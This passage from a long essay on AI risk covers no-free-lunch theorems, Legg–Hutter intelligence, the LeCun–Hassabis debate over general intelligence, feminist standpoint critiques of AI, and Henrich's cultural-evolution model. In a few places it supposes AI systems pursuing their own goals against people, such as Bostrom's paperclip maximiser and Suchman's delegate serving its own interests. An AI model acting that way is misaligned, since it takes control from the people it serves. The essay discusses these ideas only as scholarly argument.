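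Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state the general rule. With n inputs, k possible labels and m labels already seen, k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and exactly one in k of them gives any particular label to a new input. In their example, a function on the numbers 0 to 18 takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit those three facts, and as many of them take 0 to 9 as take 0 to 0, the answer most people would guess. One function that takes 0 to 9 is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), calculated modulo 19.

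For search, the theorem has a stranger consequence. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares a program that looks for low points by going downhill with one that goes uphill. Over all possible functions, each beats the other equally often once the size of the wins is counted. He derives such results from a formula that, simplified, looks like this:

expected performance of a method = sum over all problems of (probability of the problem × performance of the method on it)

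The formula is rather like Simon's scissors in that it combines the probabilities, which describe the world, with the performances, which describe the method. A method gets a good overall score when it performs well on the problems that are likely to arise. If every problem is equally likely, all methods get the same overall score.

Nobody has a good reason to think that every problem is equally likely. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out that anyone who assumes this also assumes that learning is impossible, since the next label remains a coin toss however many examples the learner has seen. Unsurprisingly, all learners then perform equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert needs to justify the assumption and has not done so.

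Wolpert replies, in effect, that he never recommended the assumption, and that rejecting it does not show which method to use instead. His example is cross-validation, in which a scientist tries several methods on data held back from training and keeps the one that does best. Suppose a colleague keeps the one that does worst. The colleague wins in as many possible worlds as the scientist does. Everybody prefers the scientist's procedure, but that preference depends on an assumption about the world that Wolpert says no one has managed to state formally.

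Experience can't supply the missing justification either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed response to every possible situation. Every set of responses is equally common. Each day the creatures face a new situation, and those with the wrong response die. After three days every survivor has a perfect record, but on the fourth day the survivors do no better than chance. Selection produces learning only if the population was biased at the start towards responses that suit the world.

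A weaker theorem still holds, and it needs no assumption about how likely each problem is. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it, for every method that relies on data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Every learner must therefore start with a bias, and no bias works well in every conceivable world.

### Scoring an agent over every possible world

One way to avoid the averages in Wolpert's theorems is to give some worlds more weight than others. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in order to turn Legg's definition of intelligence, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a number. They treat an environment as a computer program that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. The score of an agent π is

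Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, a quantity called Kolmogorov complexity. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. An agent therefore scores well by succeeding in simple worlds, and the countless patternless ones hardly matter.

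The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which is set by the reference machine that runs the program. For many purposes the choice of machine matters little, because a fixed translator converts programs for one machine into programs for another and adds only a constant to their length. Here it matters a great deal. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable way of behaving, even repeating a single action for ever, some reference machine gives a score as close to the maximum as anyone likes. On that machine, one particular world has a very short program and so dominates the sum. That world rewards the agent for sticking to the behaviour and permanently withholds reward once the agent departs from it.

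So the formula gives a different scale of intelligence for each choice of reference machine, and mathematics alone doesn't determine which one to use. The machines that produce absurd rankings are contrived, and nobody would pick one to compare a person with a chess program. But people judge them to be contrived from experience of this world, and Legg and Hutter hoped to do without that kind of judgement.

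### Octopuses, coins and the structure of the world

François Chollet, who created a widely used deep learning library, took the theorems further in his 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. He argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because no problem-solving method can beat chance over all possible problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

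Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main objection is that the theorems average over worlds with no pattern, while our world has patterns.

He illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Someone who considers every sequence of heads and tails equally likely will still say 50% for the next toss after seeing a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession does better. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads equal to

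(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at one half before any tosses, and at five sixths after four heads and no tails. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, and 146 of the first 200 tosses are heads, the rule gives 147/202, or just under 73%. A specialist who already knew the 73% figure would have done better on the early tosses, but has almost no advantage after 200. If the coin instead lands heads 7% of the time, the specialist's estimate of 73% is badly wrong, while Laplace's rule adapts.

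Yudkowsky then arranges predictors in order of generality. Laplace's rule covers more cases than a fixed guess of 73%. A person covers more still, and on seeing heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails will spot the cycle, while the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads. He places Solomonoff induction above the person. It is an ideal method that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer could carry it out in full, but it shows that a method can be more general than a person. When the coin is fair, none of these methods does much worse than the others, so the more general ones lose little accuracy.

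He responds to Chollet's octopus example by pointing out that humans have walked on the Moon. Evolution did not prepare them for it, but the Moon has enough in common with the Earth for people to apply what they already know. He also argues that Chollet's conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that any learner needs some experience of a new problem, because the learner may not need much. An AI might master an octopus's body after only three days.

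Yudkowsky's reply seems to me sound as an answer to the theorems, and he appeals to our world, which is the one that matters for risk.

This is a good answer to the claim that general ability is impossible, but it doesn't show how general a learner can be in practice. There are many kinds of structure, and a method that finds one kind may miss another. We still need evidence to answer Wolpert's question of which bias suits the world.

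In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real data sets far below the size that random labels would need, which confirms that real data are unusually regular. They then rearranged tables of figures, on subjects such as airline delays, as pictures and gave them to networks designed to recognise images. The tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph, but the networks still learned patterns that held for new cases. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave higher probabilities to number sequences with simple rules, and even untrained networks with random parameters showed some of the same bias.

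A single broad bias towards simplicity therefore seems to suit many subjects. But the evidence probably overstates how regular the world is, because people tend to collect and publish data where they expect to find a pattern.

### From general intelligence to fast learning

In 2019 Chollet proposed a definition that depends less on the word "general". He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If two chess players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

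On this definition, a system can be powerful without being very intelligent. A skill learned over ten million games is as useful as the same skill learned over a hundred. Inefficient learning also matters less for software than for people, because a developer can pay for the training once and copy the result. It would still be a handicap where experience is scarce or slow to gather.

The argument over the word "general" resumed in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was leaving the technology company Meta. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. He argued that people seem general to themselves only because they don't notice what they can't do. For example,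 he said humans are terrible at chess because they lack the memory to search through enough moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he held that brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was impressed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

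*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, gives his side of the argument at greater length. It answers Hassabis that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. The paper is right that Hassabis's criterion is too weak. A home computer from the 1980s would also meet it if given unlimited memory, so the criterion can't explain why people achieve more than octopuses. But the chess example is no stronger. It shows that a machine can beat people at one task, which nobody disputes, but it is little evidence of how many different tasks people can learn.

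Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to drop AGI as a goal and pursue "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do, though they leave open what counts as useful. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. LeCun has made a similar point about current language models, using a line he attributes to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know" (quoted in The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*).

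The proposal includes a prediction that specialized systems will outperform general ones. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein shapes by concentrating on that one task, and they argue that the same AI should not also be used for unrelated tasks such as folding laundry. Part of their case is that a system with finite energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, would have almost nothing left for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share of energy. Goldblum and colleagues give reasons to doubt that assumption, because what a network learns from one subject can be useful in another when the two share structure.

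Goldfeder and colleagues also concede that one system could match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each problem to the right one. This concession matters more for risk than their main claim does. Such a system could do everything its parts can do, and people facing it would have no reason to care whether its abilities came from one general method or many narrow ones.

So this criticism of AGI does not refute step 1 of the risk argument. A machine that can learn to beat people at anything they do would be better than them at solving problems by any ordinary standard. LeCun's own reason for not fearing such a machine is that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. That is an objection to step 4, and its strength does not depend on whether intelligence is perfectly general.

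### What the theorems rule out

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner does best in every conceivable world, and that data alone cannot prove a learner's starting assumptions correct. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from them that every claim about general learning assumes a particular range of tasks. That is true, and anyone who claims that an AI is "generally" more capable than people should be ready to say which tasks they mean.

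But a risk argument depends only on the tasks that bring power on Earth. An AI that outperforms people at all of these must do worse than people on some other conceivable problems, but those may be problems in worlds where the future bears no relation to the past, and failing at them would not reduce the AI's power here. The theorems apply equally to humans and chimpanzees, yet humans gained control over the chimpanzees' habitat.

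The theorems leave open whether skill at one real task carries over to another. Chalmers's argument depends on such transfer, for example from programming to politics or war. Programming offers a learner millions of examples and a quick test of every attempt. Politics and war offer few precedents and slow results, and opponents change their behaviour once they see what the learner is doing. Yudkowsky's coin, by contrast, does not react to predictions. His argument makes it plausible that one method could learn about all these subjects, but he gives no estimate of how well it would do in the hardest of them.

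A predictor's information may matter as much as its method. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that how short a description can be depends on what its reader already has. The words "Text of Hamlet" identify all of *Hamlet* for a reader who knows where to find the play, while another reader would need the full text. They therefore adapt Solomonoff induction to start from whatever information a predictor already has, which they call its vantage point. They prove that another predictor can do better than this ideal only to the extent that it already contains extra information about the data. A language model trained on much of what people have written starts from a vantage point that is better in many respects than any one person's. Yet even with unlimited computing power, it could make worse predictions about a strike than a union official who knows what the members have told her in private.

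## Feminist criticism of knowledge from no position, from the 1980s

The union official can predict a strike better than a machine because the members confide in her. In the 1980s feminist theorists argued more broadly that people's place in society affects what they get to hear, which questions they ask and what they take for granted. They applied this to scientists too, and argued that no method removes the influence completely. They opposed the ideal of knowledge that bears no trace of the knower's position. Many writers now call this ideal the view from nowhere, after the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986), although Nagel defended the ideal as well as criticising it.

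### What stepping back leaves out

Nagel had already set out his position in his lectures *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979). He treats objectivity as a method in which a person steps back from her view of something and forms a new picture that includes both the thing and her way of seeing it. Physics did this in stages. People first noticed that they perceive objects because objects act on their bodies. They then reasoned that the properties causing these perceptions also affect other objects and exist when nobody is looking, so the properties need not resemble the way they appear. Finally, they described the properties without mentioning a perceiver, explaining a tomato's redness, for example, by the wavelengths its skin reflects.

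Nagel points out that a creature with none of our senses could understand physics in this form, as long as it could reason and do mathematics. So his account gives no reason to expect a machine without eyes to be bad at physics.

The method leaves out how red looks to the person who sees it. Nagel thinks people can go some way towards an objective account of experience by treating their own point of view as one among many, but that any such account will be incomplete. He adds that this limit would apply to "any objective intelligence, however powerful", which would include a superintelligence. The limit would probably reduce a superintelligence's power very little, since an anaesthetist, for example, can stop a patient's pain without knowing exactly how it feels.

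### The god trick

The historian of science Donna Haraway made a more political objection in *Situated Knowledges* (1988). She called the view from nowhere a "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from no particular place. She thought the people who claimed this view were mostly white men in powerful institutions, who treated their own position as neutral and everyone else's as a source of bias.

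Haraway made her case with the instruments that seem to come closest to a god's view. A book for the National Geographic Society's centenary printed colour pictures of the outer planets that people had reassembled from digital signals and then enhanced with colour, though readers could easily take them for plain records. Satellites, electron microscopes and insects' eyes all register some things and miss others. Haraway says she learned this partly from walking her dogs, which see little colour but smell far more than she can.

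She concluded that only a partial perspective can be objective, because she thought of objectivity in terms of accountability. If a researcher says what her position is and what instruments she used, other people can work out what she might have missed, which is much harder if she claims to have no position.

Haraway was equally critical of relativism, the view that every position is as good as any other. She had been drawn to the argument that science is only a form of persuasion, but became more nervous the further she took it. She complained that it had given feminists one more excuse not to learn modern physics or repair their own cars. She wanted to be able to say that some accounts of the world are more faithful than others. A relativist claims to be everywhere equally, and so has no more reason to examine any particular position than someone who claims to be nowhere. Haraway thought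 oppressed people had a better chance of noticing the god trick, but she warned against romanticising them and said their views need examining too.

Haraway rejected the idea that adding up partial views produces a complete one. By her argument, a language model does not gain a complete view from being trained on text by people in a vast number of positions. The training text also gives those positions very different weights. The web has far more English than Amharic, for example, and the developer has to decide what to do about the imbalance.

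Her essay does not provide a procedure for choosing between two people who are both open about where they stand and still disagree.

### Strong objectivity

The philosopher Sandra Harding came closer to providing one. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), she argues that when several teams repeat an experiment, a result affected by one team's values will stand out from the others. But repeating the experiment won't reveal an assumption that every team shares, because it won't make their results differ. Harding adds that the usual rules of scientific method cover testing a hypothesis but give little guidance on how scientists choose a problem or the concepts they use to describe it, so shared assumptions can enter there as well.

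Her remedy, which she calls strong objectivity, is to study the researchers as critically as they study everything else, and to begin from the lives of people the institution has pushed to the margins. She borrows an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of caring for bodies and cleaning the places where people live. This frees some men for abstract work, and the better the women do this work, the more the men see it as part of nature rather than as labour. Someone who starts from the women's lives will ask why women do this work and how the arrangement affects the economy and the state.

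Harding draws research questions from the lives of oppressed people, but she does not say that those people are automatically right. The answers may lie elsewhere, for example with the people who make policy. A researcher does not have to belong to the group either. Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave, but he understood the relation of master and slave by thinking about it from the slave's side. In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), the philosopher Alison Wylie states the general claim cautiously, saying that people whom a social order keeps down may know some things better than those it favours.

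Harding also denies being a relativist. She holds that some starting points are better than others, and that feminist claims often contradict older ones, just as the claim that the earth is round contradicts the claim that it is flat.

The first half of her argument, that a group can't find an error by comparing its members if they all make it, is very hard to dispute. The second half, that starting from the margins tends to correct such errors, is an empirical claim, and it is easier to see how it would improve an account of housework than an account of electrons. The first half matters more for AI. Copies of one model that check each other's work resemble a scientific community whose members all had the same education. Agreement among a thousand copies is little protection against a mistake that came from their training.

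### Whose common sense went into the machine

In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), Alison Adam applied this kind of criticism to AI. She focused on two large projects in symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs manipulate explicit statements by rules. In *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (2022), Keyes and Creel retell her case and extend it to machine learning.

Douglas Lenat founded the first project, Cyc, in 1984. Expert systems then covered one field in detail and failed unpredictably near its limits. Lenat hoped to fix this by giving a computer the millions of things that everybody is supposed to know, which his staff entered one at a time. According to one entry, a driver in late twentieth-century America who is less than five miles an hour over the limit is unlikely to get a ticket. The builders labelled this as knowledge rather than belief. Adam objected that the chance of a ticket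 also depends on the driver's age, race and gender and on the type of car.

The entry could be true despite her objection. Suppose the police ticket one group of drivers on one such trip in a thousand, and another group on one in two hundred. A ticket is unlikely for both groups, but the second group's risk is five times as high, and nobody could learn that from the entry. The builders acknowledged the source of their facts by calling the contents of the database "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe".

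The second project was Soar, founded by Herbert Simon's collaborator Allen Newell. Soar solves a problem by searching through possible states for one that matches its goal. Its builders took its strategies from studies of how young male students at the Carnegie Institute of Technology solved problems. Adam complained that the builders treated who the subjects were as irrelevant to whether the theory held for everyone.

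Adam also proposed a different design for legal programs. Most predicted whether a case would succeed, but hers would show users similar past cases and let them decide whether to go ahead. In *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity*, Adam and Furnival described their work on a program to advise people on sex discrimination law, and warned that AI systems look "perspectiveless" when they may leave out other kinds of knowledge.

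Machine learning has mostly replaced hand-written facts, but Keyes and Creel argue that the old problem remains because developers take data from sources such as Wikipedia and Flickr, which cover some people's knowledge much better than others'. They doubt that adding more people's data is enough. When critics showed that facial recognition was biased, technology companies used the finding to justify collecting images of a wider range of faces. Keyes and Creel are more hopeful about federated learning, in which each group keeps its own data and shares only what a model has learned from it.

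### The people behind autonomous machines

After her study of the photocopier, Lucy Suchman turned to the work that people do to make machines look independent. In her lecture *Figuring Service in Discourses of ICT*, from about 2001, she discussed the software agents that companies were then promising. In one scenario, from *Scientific American*, an agent found a physiotherapist for someone's mother and fitted the appointments around the family's diaries. Suchman compared such agents to Jeeves, P. G. Wodehouse's perfect valet, who knows what his employer wants before his employer does.

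Suchman noticed a difficulty in this picture, which is that people want an agent to act without instructions and also to do exactly what they would have wished. Management theorists had long recognised that the more freedom a delegate has to pursue its own interests, the less its employer can rely on it. This is close to step 4 of the risk argument, although Suchman reached it by thinking about servants and employees.

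She also complained that the promise of perfect service hides the people who provide it. She repeats a story from the literary scholar Katherine Hayles about the Macy conferences, where scientists discussed information and control in the 1940s and 1950s. A photograph from 1953 shows the scientists round a table and an assistant, Janet Freed, with her back to the camera, reaching towards a machine. A man who dictates a letter and later finds it on his desk can easily believe that his words alone produced it, but Freed knew that someone had to do the work. In *Agencies in Technology Design* Suchman concludes more generally that when people overlook this labour, machines seem more mysterious than they are.

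Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives recent examples from a researcher who spent a year in a robotics laboratory. At one conference, a humanoid robot hugged a speaker on request while an operator hidden from the audience controlled its every movement through a headset. In a robot race, two engineers held a frame to catch one humanoid if it fell and two more steered it, but the person filming kept all four out of the shot. Waymo's chief safety officer told the US Senate in 2026 that remote workers in the Philippines step in when one of its driverless cars meets a situation it can't resolve.

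The essay concludes that machine autonomy is a performance and not a real feature. That is true of the hug but overstated for the cars, which call for help only when they get stuck. The less often they call, the more autonomous they are, and engineers can try to reduce the number of calls. Hidden labour is a good reason to distrust a demonstration, but it is much weaker evidence of what machines will be able to do in five years, since developers often use people's corrections to train systems that later work without them.

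### Who decides what counts as AGI

In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (2023), Suchman asked how people came to treat AI as a single thing. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart asked a similar question about definitions of AGI in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024). They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does, so anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities are worth having.

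Definitions of AGI support this. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition under which the unpaid care in Smith's example hardly counts. Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Steve Wozniak's test is to walk into an average American home and make coffee, while a 2023 framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues leaves out physical tasks. A system could pass some of these tests and fail others, and no experiment can determine which test is right.

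Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors also object that most definitions treat intelligence purely as a means to whatever goal an agent has. They suggest that it could include judging which goals are worth pursuing. Changing the definition this way would change what people call a dangerous machine without making it safer. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even if that AI were unintelligent by definition, it could still be very good at obtaining the steel to make them.

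In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term "AGI" does practical harm by making people think they agree on a goal when they don't. They say it also encourages "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals and to let more people help choose them.

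This is good advice for anyone who has to test or regulate a system, but the risk argument can be made without the word. *Unsocial Intelligence* itself notes that Bostrom's 2014 book does not require a superintelligence to be general.

### Which people language models resemble

Psychologists have tried to measure a language model's position by giving it surveys. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, which about 94,000 people in 65 countries had answered. For each country, they calculated how closely GPT's answers matched the population's. The match tended to be weaker for countries at a greater cultural distance from the United States, a measure of how differently people there answer such surveys. The correlation was −0.70, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation between countries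 in how closely GPT matched their populations.

The result concerns the answers a model gives by default, and the model may contain more information than those answers show. An American diplomat might answer such a survey like other Americans and still predict quite well what Ethiopians would say. Yan Tao and colleagues tested something like this in 2024 by telling OpenAI's models to answer as a person from a particular country. For 71% to 81% of countries, this brought the newer models' answers closer to those that people there actually gave. Jackson Lu and colleagues reported in 2025 that when GPT was asked questions in Chinese instead of English, its answers put more weight on relationships and context, as Chinese people's answers tend to do.

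Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell questioned the whole method in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that models' apparent values changed with details such as answer format, that agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict agreement on others, and that instructions to adopt a culture's perspective had erratic effects. A single correlation therefore makes a model's position look more stable than it is. The models are still biased, since such instructions are needed mainly for people unlike those who wrote most of the training data, but their default answers are poor evidence of what they cannot learn.

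The position of a tool may matter more when many people rely on it. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued this about science in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). Some researchers hope to use language models in place of human volunteers. Messeri and Crockett feared that scientists would then drift towards questions AI can help with, and mistake these for all the questions there are. They also feared that scientists would see AI as having no standpoint, or as representing every standpoint, the two errors Haraway described.

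Some evidence now supports the first fear. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences for a study that *Nature* published in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics shrank by nearly 5% as AI use spread. The study can't fully separate the effect of AI from the choices of the scientists who use it, who may already prefer subjects with plenty of data. Most of the papers that used AI relied on older kinds than today's agents, which can do more of the research themselves.

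### What a position does to power

Some readers conclude from all this that an AI with a position cannot be general, and so cannot be dangerous. Neither step follows.

An idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. A proof is valid whoever finds it, and a model trained mostly on American text can be right about chemistry in Ethiopia. Harding would agree, since she holds that true beliefs have social causes, as false ones do. A system can also be partial about many things and still learn a very wide range of tasks, as people do.

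The second step fits badly with Haraway's essay. She connects the god trick with militarism and colonialism, and the people she had in mind were powerful even though their view was partial. A colonial surveyor could draw a map that left out how local people used their land, and officials could still use it to take that land, so the omissions did most harm to the people who lived there. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, likewise refuses to call AI superhuman, because it lacks consciousness and empathy, but agrees that it is dangerous to put powerful and unreliable systems in charge of infrastructure and weapons.

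Having a particular position limits power when success depends on things that other people know and don't want to reveal. If Wylie is right, people under an AI's control might understand it better in some respects than it understands them, and could use that knowledge to resist. But whoever runs the system can narrow this gap by collecting more data. For example, correcting bias in facial recognition would make surveillance work better on the people the system used to misidentify.

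Many of these critics would reply that they are asking who chooses AI's goals and who suffers when it goes wrong, not predicting how capable it will become. Those questions bear on the word "ours" in step 4, since OpenAI's customers, Waymo's remote workers and a child hit by a Waymo car do not all want the same thing. Even if an AI had no goals of its own and did exactly what its makers intended, everyone else could still lose control of their future to those makers.

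## How populations accumulate knowledge, from 2004

The makers of an AI system, like the makers of anything complicated, depend on knowledge they could never have worked out for themselves. Anthropologists call such accumulated knowledge cumulative culture. In the encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) traces the idea to 1714, when the philosopher Bernard Mandeville wrote that human achievements usually owe more to time and joint effort than to individual genius.

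A mathematical theory came much later, in 1985, when Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published a book that treated culture as something that evolves. People differ in what they know and learners choose whom to copy, so some techniques spread while others die out. In 1993 Michael Tomasello and his colleagues introduced the term "cumulative culture" to explain why human techniques build up over time while those of other animals mostly don't. Researchers often compare the process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forwards but not back. Once other people have learned an improvement, the next inventor can start from there.

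### Explorers with too little to go on

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich used cumulative culture to explain human dominance. *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016) summarises the book's thesis and broadly supports it. On this view, people live in so many habitats, and dominate most of the animals in them, because of the tools and social arrangements they have inherited rather than the cleverness of individual humans.

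Some of Henrich's evidence comes from European explorers who ran out of supplies in places where other people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were short of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves and ate large amounts of it, but they kept getting weaker, probably because it contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that reduced the danger, and the explorers seem to have skipped some of the steps. Burke and Wills died. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until a rescue party found him.

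The three men had normal brains and urgently needed a solution, but they had only weeks to rediscover a method that others had developed over a much longer time. The story is weaker evidence about someone who has years to experiment, or a laboratory. Henrich also chose expeditions that had got into trouble, so we can't use them to estimate how often clever newcomers manage on their own.

### A model of copying the best

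Henrich had already worked out how a population might gain or lose such knowledge. The model in Henrich (2004), *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, has N learners, each with some level of skill at a task such as making arrows. By "skill" he meant knowledge as well as dexterity, as Henrich (2006) explained in a reply to a critic. Each generation goes like this:

1. Every learner picks out the most skilled person in the previous generation and tries to copy them.
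2. Most learners fall short. The most common result is a skill level α below the original.
3. The results vary, and β measures by how much. Occasionally a lucky mistake or an experiment makes a learner better than the person she copied.
4. The best of these learners becomes the one whom the next generation copies.

Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail at the upper end. Its mean is 0.577β above its most common value. If N people have skills that follow this curve, the best of them will on average be β × ln N above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. So by copying the best person instead of an average one, learners gain β × ln N. Imperfect copying then costs them α − 0.577β on average. The change in mean skill from one generation to the next is the gain minus the cost:

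Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill grows if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). With α at 7 and β at 1, this threshold is about 616 people:

| Learners (N) | Change in mean skill per generation | Learners per generation who surpass the person they copied, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1.1 | 0.2 |
| 616 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2,000 | +1.2 | 1.8 |
| 20,000 | +3.5 | 18 |

With these values, only about one attempt in 1,100 improves on the original. A population of 200 produces a learner who manages this once every five or six generations, and skill declines in between. A population of 2,000 usually has one or two such learners in every generation, and everybody in the next generation copies the best of them.

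The threshold depends on how hard the skill is to copy. If β stays at 1, a skill with an α of 5 needs only about 83 learners, while one with an α of 8 needs about 1,700. A fall in population from 4,000 to 1,000 would therefore slow improvement in the easier skill and slowly destroy the harder one. Henrich's example of a hard skill is making the bone-tipped arrows of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern end of South America. Each arrow took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials, and small errors could spoil it.

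The model makes the strong assumptions that everyone can tell who is most skilled and can learn from that person, that nobody specialises, and that nobody makes up for a poor teacher by practising longer. It also assumes that the same amount of skill is lost in copying however high the skill has risen, so a population above the threshold improves for ever.

People also don't all copy the best person, since children learn a great deal from their parents. Henrich allowed for this by assuming that learners copy the best person a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise. This multiplies the whole right-hand side of his formula by p, which slows any change but leaves the threshold unchanged. But the formula assumes that nothing is lost when children copy their parents. If as much is lost as in copying anyone else, the learners who copy the best person must be numerous enough on their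 own, and the threshold could rise to as much as 616 divided by p, or about 1,230 when half of learners copy the best person. Henrich's argument still holds, but small populations are in more danger than his version implies.

Henrich was modelling craftsmen, but his formula is useful for thinking about Ngo's prediction that developers will run many copies of one AGI and let them share what they learn. If the copies are identical and reproduce each other's skills exactly, α, β and Δz are all zero because copying neither loses skill nor improves it. Such a group improves only if its members try different things. Adding members also brings diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase in N adds the same 2.3β per generation. Shortening the generation is more effective. A group that completed a round of learning in a day instead of 25 years would fit about 9,000 rounds into the same period,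 unless it had to wait for slow experiments.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal groups across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

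Some of the difference seems to reflect losses. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites, and European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Meanwhile, their stone tools improved slightly. Henrich estimated from a population of 4,000 that about 800 people would have been learning any one skill. In his view, isolation left the number of learners below the threshold for harder skills but above it for easier ones. He assumed that Tasmanians were as intelligent as anyone else.

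Other archaeologists thought the Tasmanians had simply given up practices that were no longer worth the effort, perhaps including fishing, since seals were plentiful. Henrich answered by comparing them with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who also hunted seals and lived in a colder but otherwise similar place. The Ona and Yahgan had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn clothing and bark canoes. They were also at least twice as numerous and had contact with larger populations to the north. The comparison is good evidence against climate as the sole explanation, but it can't separate the effect of population size from that of other differences between societies on different continents.

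The most thorough criticism came from Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters, mining ochre and performing long songs and dances, all of which seem harder to learn. The two sides also describe the same boats differently. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the difficult things Tasmanians still made, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull along while swimming in cold water.

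Bone points may have been part of a more complicated skill. Wear on some of them suggests that people used them to make warm clothing, which Tasmanians no longer had when Europeans met them. But the model's prediction depends on how much skill a learner typically loses when copying a bone point, a basket or a fitted cloak, and nobody has measured that. Tasmania is therefore at best a case that the model could explain. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to Vaesen in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, where they left the Tasmanian case for a separate paper and wrote that little in the theory depends on it.

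### Counting people and counting tools

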